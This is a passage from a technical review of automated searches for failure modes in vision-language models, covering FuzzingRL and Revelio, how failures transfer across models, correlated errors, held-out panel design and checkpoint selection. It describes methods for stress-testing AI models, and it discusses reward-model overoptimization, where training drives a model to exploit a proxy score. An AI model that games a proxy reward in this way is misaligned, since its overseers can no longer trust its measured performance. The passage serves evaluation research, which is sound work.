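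The targets' failure rates are hard to compare because each model faced its own questions. A steady failure rate on signs, for example, could mean that the skill is equally hard for every model, or that the questioner wrote harder questions about it when it trained against the stronger model. The choice of questioner can also change the result. The 8B model failed 23.5% of the 3B questioner's questions about user interfaces and 50.0% of the 7B questioner's, and the skill moved from the list of weaknesses specific to some models to the list of universal ones. Results for adjacency relations were steadier, with the 8B model failing 16.4% and 16.3% of the two questioners' questions.

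Some of the contrast will also be due to chance, because both lists show the ten most extreme skills out of more than a hundred, and extreme results tend to be partly luck. The count includes any skill with more than 20 questions, and a 50% failure rate on 21 questions has a standard error of 11 points. The drop from 58.2% to 12.2% is probably too large to be only noise, but the order of the skills within each list means little.

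All three targets are Qwen models between 3B and 8B, so a weakness on the universal list could be specific to Qwen. The 7B and 8B models differ mainly in generation and only slightly in size, so a skill that improves between them may have benefited from new training data or a new design rather than greater capacity. The verifier during training was also a Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, so the search may have missed weaknesses that the verifier shares with the targets.

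### Scenes found with Gemini and tried on other models

Chaudhary and colleagues ran the missing test, but used scenes from their tool Revelio instead of a question generator. In the driving experiment, the model gets a simulated road scene and must choose whether to make an emergency stop, slow down or continue. In the indoor experiment, it gets a generated picture of a kitchen and answers a question about a hazard, such as whether a child could get cut.

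Revelio tests each combination of concepts on five images and records it as a failure mode if the target gets at least three wrong. A budget of 1,000 answers is therefore enough to test 200 combinations, which Revelio can choose in two ways. Beam search starts from single concepts and repeatedly adds one more to the five combinations it has picked for their high failure rates and for being unlike one another. The second method uses half the budget on beam search, then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the failure rate of untested combinations and how uncertain each prediction is. The method then tests combinations with a high predicted failure rate or an uncertain prediction, and updates the model after each result.

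For the transfer test, Chaudhary and colleagues searched with Gemini 3 Flash as the target and took the ten combinations on which it failed most. They tested Gemini and four other models on 20 images of each combination and compared the results with failure rates on random combinations. The simulator generated more images of each combination for this test, so a chance run of five failures during the search cannot explain a high failure rate.

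| Model | Driving: random | Driving: beam search | Driving: Gaussian process | Indoor: random | Indoor: beam search | Indoor: Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (target) | 9.5% | 78.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.8% | 66.3% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.7% | 72.0% | 84.0% | 4.1% | 0% | 8.5% |
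| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 28% |

(The paper's own transfer table has 19% and 7.8% for Gemini indoors. Those are its failure rates over the whole search. The figures here come from the paper's separate test of the ten worst combinations and are the ones to set beside the other models.)

On road scenes, the failures clearly carry over to other models. On scenes found with the Gaussian process, Gemini's failure rate is 86.5 percentage points higher than on random scenes, and the other models' rates are 43 to 59 points higher, which gives transfer ratios between 0.5 and 0.7. Qwen's baseline is doubtful because another table in the paper lists its failure rate on random scenes as 41.5%, but its ratio would still be 0.51 with that figure. Haiku already fails on 45.1% of random scenes, so its failure rate had the least room to rise.

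However, many of the ten combinations are similar. The five that the paper lists from the Gaussian process all put debris 15 to 25 meters ahead in the same small simulated town, with minor additions such as a green light. The high failure rates on other models may therefore reflect one shared difficulty rather than ten.

It is also unclear how visible that debris was. In a test by Chaudhary and colleagues, Gemini correctly judged true and false statements about distant debris only 53.0% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They checked the correct driving actions by simulating what would happen to the car, which does not show whether a person would notice the debris in the picture. If people could not, the scenes would be unanswerable probes, and every model would fail them.

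This doubt doesn't apply to another of the scenes, in which a large container blocks the lane two to four meters ahead, with debris farther on and a cloudy sky. Gemini judged statements about near obstructions correctly 97.6% of the time, so the container was plainly visible, yet every model chose the wrong action in at least half of the images. This is the best example in these studies of a failure found by searching with one model that recurs in models from other companies.

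The indoor results are more mixed. Gemini, the target of the search, failed 51.5% of the time on the ten combinations from beam search, but none of the other models failed more than 2.3% of the time, so the search would look successful only if Gemini alone were tested. Two of the others failed less often than on random scenes, although Chaudhary and colleagues write that the failure rate consistently increased. The five combinations they list all contain a barefoot child and a tipped glass, and failing on such scenes seems to be peculiar to Gemini.

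The combinations from the Gaussian process did better, with failure rates of 8.5% to 30.5% on the other models. An average of 30% over ten combinations could come from three that nearly always cause failure and seven that hardly ever do. One safe scene, with an upright glass, a standing toddler and a closed cabinet, provides some evidence of this. Every model wrongly reported a danger in it at least 65% of the time.

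Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on the answer key. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 of the indoor images, on which the model under test had given 21 wrong answers. They attributed about half of these apparent failures to problems with the test itself: 4 to faulty pictures and 7 to debatable labels on scenes with a covered electrical outlet near a toddler. If most models give a cautious answer that the key marks wrong, it will look like a shared weakness, even if many parents would give the same answer.

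Chaudhary and colleagues also searched separately on each model and ranked the concepts by how often scenes containing them made that model fail. The small town from the debris scenes was among the five worst concepts for Gemini at three levels of thinking, for both Claude models and for Qwen. As with the Qwen skills, this is agreement between separate searches. It could reflect a weakness the models share, but it could also arise because hazards are hard to make out in the simulated town.

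### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash date from 2024, so the held-out results for FuzzingRL say little about the leading models of late 2026. Revelio's transfer test is more recent, but developers have released stronger models since it appeared in May 2026. (The conference paper *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models* describes the same tool under an earlier title, so it is not a second piece of evidence.)

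*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* appeared in August 2026, but its models are no newer than those in Revelio's test. It reports overall scores between 46.2 and 49.6 for nine models from OpenAI and Google, including Gemini-3-Pro, with GPT-5-nano (49.6) about level with GPT-5.2 (49.0). These similar totals don't show that the models fail on the same questions, because two models that each fail half of a test could share all of their failures or none of them. Showing transfer would require each model's results on each question, or a comparison with questions written before the search had adapted to any model.

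## Why models share errors, and which models belong in a held-out panel

Two VLMs may fail the same question because they use the same image encoder or were trained on the same data. Both may also answer from language patterns that override the image, or the task may be hard for any model with their design. Each cause should produce a different pattern of transfer between models.

| Possible cause | Which other models should fail | A way to check |
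|---|---|---|
| Same image encoder | VLMs with that encoder, whatever their language model | Swap the encoder and keep everything else |
| Language habits | VLMs with any encoder, when the wording or the scene suggests an answer | Blur the relevant part of the image and see whether the answer changes |
| Overlapping training data | Models of any design that learned from the same material | Compare well-documented subjects with obscure ones |
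| A task that is hard for the whole design | Nearly all VLMs, large and small, but not people | Vary one feature of the task and compare with people |

### Visual information that models have but don't use

The image encoder is a likely cause of shared errors, because VLMs built on CLIP did badly on image pairs that CLIP confuses. On simpler questions, however, it seems to cause only a minority of errors. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the model's internal representation of the picture contained the right answer.

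They took the vectors for the image patches that cover the object and passed them through the part of the language model that normally turns vectors into words. If a car is yellow, "yellow" should rank above "red" and "blue". A small classifier uses these rankings from every layer to predict whether the evidence is there, and a second classifier does the same for the object itself. In both VLMs the picture comes before the question in the sequence, so the patch vectors can't contain information from the question.

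By this measure, the models had the evidence they needed in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. After allowing for classifier mistakes, the figures are at least 77.5% and 61.0%. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder and Qwen has its own, so a shared encoder can't explain why both fail to use visual evidence. Veikherman and colleagues also increased the models' attention to the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the evidence was present and 12% of the others. This supports their diagnosis, although most of the errors remained.

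These percentages show where in the model the errors arise, but not whether LLaVA and Qwen fail the same questions. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) compares six VLMs question by question. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the test.

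Blurring tended to have little effect on the same questions across models. When Zhang ranked the questions by how much the blurring affected each model, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.40. It was 0.51 for models of the same family and 0.37 for models of different families, so most of the similarity doesn't depend on family. The encoders usually detected the blurring. On 83 questions where it hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier using each model's own encoder could tell blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models changed their top answer only 2% to 11% of the time.

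A model that ignores the blurred part of an image may be answering from patterns in language, or it may be guessing from the rest of the scene, since a kitchen usually has a sink. Such guesses are often right. On POPE, which tests whether an object is in the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B failed 10.5% of the fifth of questions that blurring affected least and none of the fifth that it affected most. On MMVP, a set of image pairs that CLIP confuses, the pattern reversed: the model failed 15.0% of the least affected fifth and 25.0% of the most affected fifth. Ignoring the image could therefore explain some shared errors about which objects are present, but it does not explain shared errors about fine visual differences well.

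Zhang suspects the cause is contrastive pretraining, in which an encoder learns to match images with their captions. He says all six encoders were trained this way, so his experiment can't test whether it is the cause.

### Missing facts and tasks that defeat most models

Some questions require knowledge as well as visual recognition. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four VLMs questions such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. They counted a model as recognizing the insect if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If a model recognized the insect but got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the insect's name included. A model that then answered correctly knew the fact but had not recalled it from the picture, while one that failed again probably didn't know it.

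Across the four models, unknown facts accounted for 50.7% to 63.8% of the questions about plants and animals, and for 36.8% to 37.7% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The figures are similar for models from three developers, as one would expect if their training data lacked many of the same facts. But Vo and colleagues don't compare the models question by question, so each could be missing different facts. They also dropped every question that any of the four models answered correctly from a blank picture, which raised the failure rates of all four.

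Path following is more likely to be hard for all models with this design. Hong and colleagues also gave six VLMs simple circuit diagrams with no crossing wires. The best model, Gemini3-Flash, traced 76.7% of the wires correctly, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.5, traced 12.5%. In 40% to 54% of each model's errors, it started correctly and then jumped to a neighboring wire.

In this task, unlike in the color questions, the encoder loses information. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B to read the color of a dot on a line and to predict the color of the next dot. When they added two parallel lines, accuracy stayed at 100% for the dot's own color but fell from 57.0% to 36.6% for the next dot's color. They found a similar decline in InternVL3.5-8B, and larger encoders did little better, so the problem isn't confined to one encoder.

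The task isn't beyond current VLMs either. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals rose by 55.5 points, while most of the other models gained little. A failure that seems universal can therefore disappear in one model when a tester changes a setting, so testers should report how much reasoning they allowed each model in a panel.

### Do different models give the same wrong answer?

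Models often repeat their own mistakes. Hong and colleagues ran each model three times on the spirals, where the model has to list eight colored dots in order. Agreement between runs on which images the model got right, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence from 41.7% of the time (Kimi-K3) to 74.3% (GLM-4.6V). Chance can't explain this, because eight colors can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

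Hong and colleagues' error counts allow only a limited comparison, because they don't report how often different models gave the same wrong sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B failed all 100 of the tightest spirals in every run. Claude's first mistake was a jump to the neighboring turn on an average of 61.7 images, and Qwen's was on an average of 80.3. So on average, both made this kind of mistake on at least 42 of the same images, though not necessarily at the same dot. Gemini3-Flash jumped to the neighboring turn on only 3.3, so its failures were mostly of other kinds.

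More direct evidence comes from text models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options. When two models both failed, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choices. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports average agreement of 87% and attributes much of it to tempting wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* adjusts for such options and still finds agreement of about 0.14 among 38 models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

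Kim and colleagues also found that Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and the closely related text model Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, agreement was about 5.5 points higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy, but only 2.2 points higher when the models had the same developer.

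Attacks on an image's pixels seem to transfer much less. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 VLMs and found that images optimized to make one model misbehave rarely worked on others. Such images exploit the exact parameters of the model they were made for. Natural questions may transfer better because they rely on words and visible objects that all VLMs learn about from similar material.

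### How many independent models a panel is worth

If the models in a panel tend to fail together, each one adds less information. The usual correction is the one for questions that share an image, with models in place of questions:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Five models whose errors correlate at 0.6 have an effective size of 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent models. Three whose errors correlate at 0.2 have an effective size of 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1, so the smaller panel is more informative. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.6 it cannot exceed about 1.7, however many models the panel includes.

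*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine text models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of 21 judge configurations correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

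Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, measured the same thing for 17 VLMs from eight families.

| Questions | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families | Effective size reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, everyday photographs | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.86 |
| TextVQA, text in images | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.59 |
| GQA, relations between objects | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.49 |

Bugaud calculates effective sizes with the participation ratio, which squares the correlations and so gives larger numbers. With the formula above, his VQAv2 correlations give the 17 models an effective size of only about 1.7. The effective size of the panel of 32 text models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) also depended heavily on the measure. The panel was worth about two votes by Kohli's method and between 4.2 and 6.5 by a measure based on the participation ratio.

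The formula with these correlations is too pessimistic for a study of transfer. It treats everything that models share as a nuisance, which makes sense when they vote on the right answer. But a held-out panel is supposed to detect questions that are hard for models in general, and some of the correlation comes from that general difficulty. Only the extra similarity between related models makes panel members redundant.

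If the correlation of 0.53 between families in Bugaud's VQAv2 figures reflects only general difficulty, then by a rough calculation relatives share (0.67 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 30%, of the remaining variation. With r = 0.3, five relatives are worth about 2.3 unrelated models instead of 1.4. A better value for r would come from training several generators and checking whether the models' gains rise and fall together, which none of these studies did.

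### Which models to include

A panel member should have had no part in the search, whether as target, judge or starting point for the generator, and should share as few parts as possible with models that did. Brand names don't reliably show which models share parts. Of the five held-out models in FuzzingRL, Qwen3-VL-32B belongs to the same family as the target and the generator, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B contains a Qwen language model, and GPT-4o was the main judge during training. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B are the more independent tests.

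Models related to the target can still be useful for comparison. Suppose one model shares only the target's encoder and another shares only its language model. If only the first shows a large increase in failure rate, the encoder is probably responsible. Comparing two sizes of the same model can show whether a weakness fades with scale, as weaknesses in some skills did among Jain and colleagues' Qwen targets. But testers should count each family of related models once when averaging, or the family with the most models will dominate the result.

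Bugaud found that a weighted vote of the best model from each of the eight families was nearly as accurate on VQAv2 as a vote of all 17 models (86.63% versus 86.70%). The two groups tied on GQA, but the smaller one scored 0.74 points lower on TextVQA. The near ties suggest that the nine extra models added little new information, although voting accuracy doesn't measure transfer.

At least one panel member should be stronger than the target, to test whether the weakness is likely to persist in the next round of releases. If the stronger model's gain is close to zero while weaker models' gains are large, the search has probably found weaknesses that better models no longer have.

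The strongest models tend to make similar errors, so filling the panel with them would be a mistake. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raised the panel's accuracy. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th of 32 in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

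When developers don't disclose a model's parts, its answers can partly indicate how independent it is of other models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* compresses two models' answers to open-ended prompts, separately and together. If compressing them together saves a lot of space, the answers have patterns in common. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, after a correction for how often each character appears. The relationship is too weak to certify any pair as independent, but it could help a tester choose between two candidates. The tester can check more directly by running the candidates on ordinary questions and correlating their errors.

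### Why selection and final testing need different models

Testers need two separate panels of held-out models, one for choosing a checkpoint of the generator and one for measuring how well that checkpoint's questions transfer. If they use the same panel for both, the measured transfer will tend to be too high because of the same selection effect that made AdVQA's target look too weak.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the panel measures each one's gain with an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, because it is the score with the largest upward error.

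Testing the chosen checkpoint on new images removes any advantage it got by luck on the old ones. But it may also have been chosen because it suits quirks of the models in the selection panel, and those quirks will raise its score on new images too. The only way to detect this is to test the checkpoint against models that had no influence on the choice.

The problem grows each time someone consults the panel. A researcher might see a low gain, change the reward, retrain the generator, and keep the change if the score improves. After enough rounds, this process indirectly optimizes the generator against the panel, even though the generator never trains on the panel's answers.

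*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. In its simulation, the labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who used the held-out data to help choose variables, then tested on the same data, measured an accuracy above 60%. The paper's remedy is to give the analyst access to the held-out data only through an algorithm. The algorithm returns the training result unless the held-out result differs from it by more than a set amount, in which case it returns the held-out result with random noise added.

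That remedy works when there are thousands of held-out examples, because a little noise is enough to hide the influence of any one of them. A panel may have only four or five models, and noise large enough to hide one model's quirks would also hide most differences between checkpoints. Testers could use the method to protect a large set of held-out images, but for the models it is simpler and safer to use the final test panel only once, after everything else is fixed. If the result leads them to change the generator, that panel becomes a selection panel and they need new models for the next final test.

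Reusing a panel probably does less damage when the question generators being compared are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that image classifiers developed for the much-used ImageNet test agreed with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply. It also proved that such similarity limits overfitting, because testing many near-copies gives fewer separate chances of a lucky score. Neighboring checkpoints of a generator probably write similar questions, so comparing ten of them should inflate the best score less than comparing ten generators trained with different rewards. Similarity among the panel's own models still makes the panel less informative.

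Newly released VLMs can replenish a final test panel, because a model that comes out after the generator is finished can't have influenced any choice made in building it. However, a new version of a model from the selection panel may share the old version's quirks.

### Rotating families when few are available

An office with access to only three unrelated families may not want to reserve one solely for the final test. It can rotate them, using two to choose a checkpoint and the third to test it, until each family has been the test once. Models from the same family have to stay together in each rotation, because a 32B model isn't a fresh test of a checkpoint that its family's 8B model helped choose.

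Here is an invented example in which the office picks the checkpoint with the highest average gain.

| Checkpoint | Gain on family B | Gain on family C | Gain on family D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 6 points | 5 points | 7 points | 6.0 points |
| Round 4 | 11 points | 8 points | 6 points | 8.3 points |
| Round 6 | 9 points | 12 points | 3 points | 8.0 points |

If the office used all three families both to choose a round and to measure the gain, it would pick round 4 and report a gain of 8.3 points. With rotation, choosing with B and C gives round 6, which gains only 3 points on D. Choosing with B and D gives round 4, which gains 8 on C, and choosing with C and D gives round 6, which gains 9 on B. The gain on the held-out families averages 6.7 points. The low result for D also suggests that later training may suit some families and not others, which the 8.3-point average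 does not show.

The 6.7 points estimate how well this way of choosing a checkpoint works on a new family, not how well round 4 or round 6 does, because the rotations picked different checkpoints. The rotations also share most of their data, so their three results are weaker evidence than three separate experiments. If the office uses all three families to pick the checkpoint it will release, it will have no held-out family left to test that checkpoint on. If it changes the generator because of the rotation results, all three families will have influenced the search, and rotating them again won't make them held out.

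## Choosing the stopping point

Xu and colleagues used three held-out models to decide when to stop training the FuzzingRL generator, because the target model's failure rate rises whether or not a generator has begun to exploit that model's quirks.

### FuzzingRL's failure rates by round

The target's failure rate rose from 13.42% to 34.47% over the first four rounds and kept rising after that. The failure rates of the three held-out VLMs peaked around round four, then levelled off or fell. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator was over-specializing to the target, and they kept the checkpoint from round four.

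If the held-out models' failure rates level off, further training makes the questions harder only for the target. If the rates fall, the later questions are easier for other models than the earlier ones were, so the generator has shifted from targeting some shared weaknesses to targeting ones specific to the target model.

It is hard to tell which happened, because Xu and colleagues give neither the size of the fall nor its margin of error in their discussion. With 24 questions about each of 100 photographs, as in the earlier example of clustered questions, the difference between two rounds would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a fall of less than about 4 points could easily be noise.

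A flat curve can also look like a peak. If the true rate were the same in rounds four, five and six, round four would still have a one-in-three chance of having the highest measured rate, and the chart would then show a decline that never happened. Seeing that decline in all three models would be weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answer the same questions, and a set that was easy by chance in round five would lower all three curves. Having each checkpoint write several sets of questions would reveal this noise. Repeating the training from different random starts would show whether the peak tends to come at the same round.

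Even a real fall might have causes other than quirks of the target. The generator might have begun to repeat itself or to write more unanswerable questions, which would change the mix of photographs and abilities among the valid questions. Xu and colleagues give figures for repetition and unanswerable questions at the checkpoint they chose, but not at later ones.

The rise in the target's failure rate also needs checking, because training may have rewarded questions on which GPT-4o, the main judge, marked the target's correct answers wrong. If GPT-4o also judged the answers at each round, the target's measured failure rate could keep rising without the target making any more mistakes. Those questions would not count as failures for any model if people judged the answers instead.

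Three models are also a small sample of VLMs, and a stronger or newer model might peak at a different round.

Stopping at round four was still sensible, though the evidence supports that choice better than it supports the explanation. If the held-out rates had only levelled off, Xu and colleagues lost little by stopping, and if the rates were falling, more training would have made the generator worse for testing other models.

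The choice of round may make the final results look slightly too good. Xu and colleagues report final accuracies for five held-out models but do not say that they kept any of these separate from the models used to choose the round. If three rounds near the peak were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the round with the best score would look about 1.7 points too good on average, and new photographs would remove only part of that bias. At least two of the five models cannot have been among the three models in the chart, so separate results for those two would be a cleaner test.

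### What happens when a model optimizes a proxy

The same pattern appears when developers train language models on human preferences. They often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the developers want, just as the target's failures in FuzzingRL are a proxy for the failures of VLMs in general.

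Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes on too long. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

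For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point, measures how far training has moved the model. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so halving β moves the peak much farther out. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also reduced the damage from over-optimization. By contrast, the gold scores of two language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

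FuzzingRL's training method, DPO, can still over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits this family of methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

How much training a proxy can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true reward in a simplified setting where the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution:

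gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of labeled comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is also a candidate for a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving farther from the starting point cannot raise the limit. Because the logarithm grows slowly, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 with p at 1 raises the limit set by the data by only about 10%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

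Collecting more answers from the same target VLM describes that target more precisely but does not make it more like other VLMs. This limits the analogy between question generators and reward models, since a larger preference dataset does make a reward model a better guide to the preferences behind it. A tester with a large labeling budget therefore cannot assume that the extra labels make it safe to train the generator longer when its questions must also make other VLMs fail.

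Gao and colleagues also work out a simple case that helps in reading FuzzingRL's chart. Suppose a question's difficulty for the target is the sum of X, its difficulty for VLMs in general, and Z, some extra difficulty for the target alone. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, choosing questions that are harder for the target raises their general difficulty by this share of the increase:

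share that carries over = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of any increase carries over, however far the selection goes, so transfer is incomplete but never reverses. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall, so they concluded that something beyond this kind of selection was involved. The same reasoning applies if a held-out failure rate really falls.

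Transfer can fall if the generator shifts from one kind of question to another. In an invented example, the target fails 35% of questions with an added condition and 40% of yes/no questions, while a held-out model fails 30% and 15%. With equal numbers of each, the target fails 37.5% overall and the held-out model fails 22.5%. If training then shifts the mix to 80% yes/no questions, the target's rate rises to 39% and the held-out model's falls to 18%, even though both models' failure rates on each kind of question stay the same. This could happen in FuzzingRL, which fixes the ability that each question tests but lets the generator learn which question styles to favor. A tester can check by comparing the failure rates within each style from round to round. If those rates are stable, asking the later generator for a balanced mix of styles may restore the lost transfer.

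### A rule for choosing a checkpoint

Early stopping usually means ending training when performance on held-out examples stops improving, even if performance on the training examples is still getting better. For a question generator, the held-out set must include models as well as photographs.

A tester can set the following procedure before training begins:

1. Train for a fixed number of rounds and save a checkpoint after each one.
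2. Have each checkpoint write the same number of questions about the same validation photographs, with the same abilities and settings.
3. Discard any checkpoint whose unanswerable rate or repetition exceeds a preset limit.
4. Run the valid questions from the remaining checkpoints on the selection panel, and choose the checkpoint with the highest mean failure rate.
5. Run the chosen checkpoint and the baseline generator on new photographs with the final test panel, and report the gains whatever they are.

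Step 4 chooses the round t that maximizes

mean failure rate(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

where Fₖ(t) is the failure rate of model k on the valid questions from round t, and n is the number of models in the selection panel.

The limits matter because the failure rate covers only valid questions. Suppose one checkpoint has a failure rate of 24% but 30% of its questions are unanswerable, while another has rates of 21% and 8%. For every 100 questions written, the first produces about 17 real failures and the second about 19, and annotators have to discard 30 questions from the first but only 8 from the second. A 10% limit on unanswerable questions would rule out the first checkpoint. The limit on repetition should apply across the whole set of questions, not just within those about one photograph. Setting the limits after seeing the panel's results would give the tester another way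 to pick a favorable checkpoint.

Here is an invented example in which every checkpoint meets the limits. The panel means have a standard error of 1.8 points.

| Round | Target's failure rate | Panel's mean failure rate | Transfer ratio since round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 12% | – |
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 18% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 34% | 21% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 37% | 20.5% | 0.35 |
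| 6 | 39% | 19% | 0.27 |

The rule selects round 4, which has the highest panel mean. Using the target alone would select round 6. The transfer ratio is not useful for choosing a round because it is highest in rounds 1 and 2, when the questions are still fairly easy for all the models.

The evidence for a decline after round 4 is weak. The panel's mean falls by 2 points between rounds 4 and 6, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points if the errors in the two rounds are independent. The two extra rounds brought no visible benefit for other models, but the tester can't conclude that they did harm.

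A more cautious rule is to stop at the earliest round within one standard error of the best. The cutoff is 21 − 1.8 = 19.2%, and round 3 is the first to reach it. Stopping there saves a round of training and leaves the generator less time to specialize, but gives up an apparent 1 point on the panel and 4 points on the target.

This rule depends on how much data the tester has. If the standard error were 0.9 points, the cutoff would be 20.1% and the rule would pick round 4. If it were 4 points, the rule would pick round 2. A tester with little data therefore stops early, even if later rounds are really better. The tester can make the rule less arbitrary by using the standard error of the difference between each round and the best one, with results paired by photograph.

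### Averages, families and the least affected model

A mean can hide large differences between models. Suppose the panel in the example contains two models from family B and one each from families C and D. The table shows how many points each model's failure rate has risen since round 0.

| Round | B, large | B, small | C | D | Mean of the models | Mean of the families | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
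| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1 |

The mean gain across the four models is highest at round 4, but only because family B counts twice. Between rounds 3 and 4, the gains for B rise sharply while those for C and D fall. If each family counts once, the mean is highest at round 3, but the lead of 0.3 points is far too small to be reliable.

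Choosing the round with the highest minimum gain favors round 2, the last one before D's gain begins to shrink. This suits a tester who wants questions that are harder for every kind of model. But the result then depends on one model's gain, which is noisier than an average. If a very strong model's failure rate barely rises in any round, the rule could choose almost at random. The rule should use gains rather than raw failure rates, because the strongest model usually has the lowest failure rate regardless of training.

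The average by family is the best default for an office that doesn't know which VLM it will test next. The individual gains should appear beside it so readers can see when one family benefits at the expense of another.

### How long to keep training

Training and testing each round costs money, so a tester may want to stop before completing the fixed number of rounds. A common approach is to stop after a set number of rounds, known as the patience, without a new best result. In the example, a patience of one ends training after round 5 and a patience of two ends it after round 6. In both cases, the tester goes back to the checkpoint from round 4.

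Low patience is risky when results are noisy. If the panel's mean in round 4 had come out at 19.5% instead of 21%, a difference of less than one standard error, a patience of one would have ended training there and chosen round 3. A patience of two would have continued to round 5, where the mean was 20.5%.

Waiting longer before stopping also helps testers avoid assuming that transfer always peaks early. In experiments on image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that some attacks transferred better when they were optimized for longer. This is evidence against treating four rounds as a general rule, but it doesn't show that FuzzingRL stopped too soon, because those attacks altered pixels and did not involve question generators. A tester who uses a new generator, target or reward should train at least once well past the apparent peak to see how transfer changes.

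The number of rounds is a poor way to compare projects, since the size of the update can vary from round to round. KL divergence from the starting generator is better for comparing runs of the same method, but Gao and colleagues found that it does not work across methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

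### Making the generator specialize less

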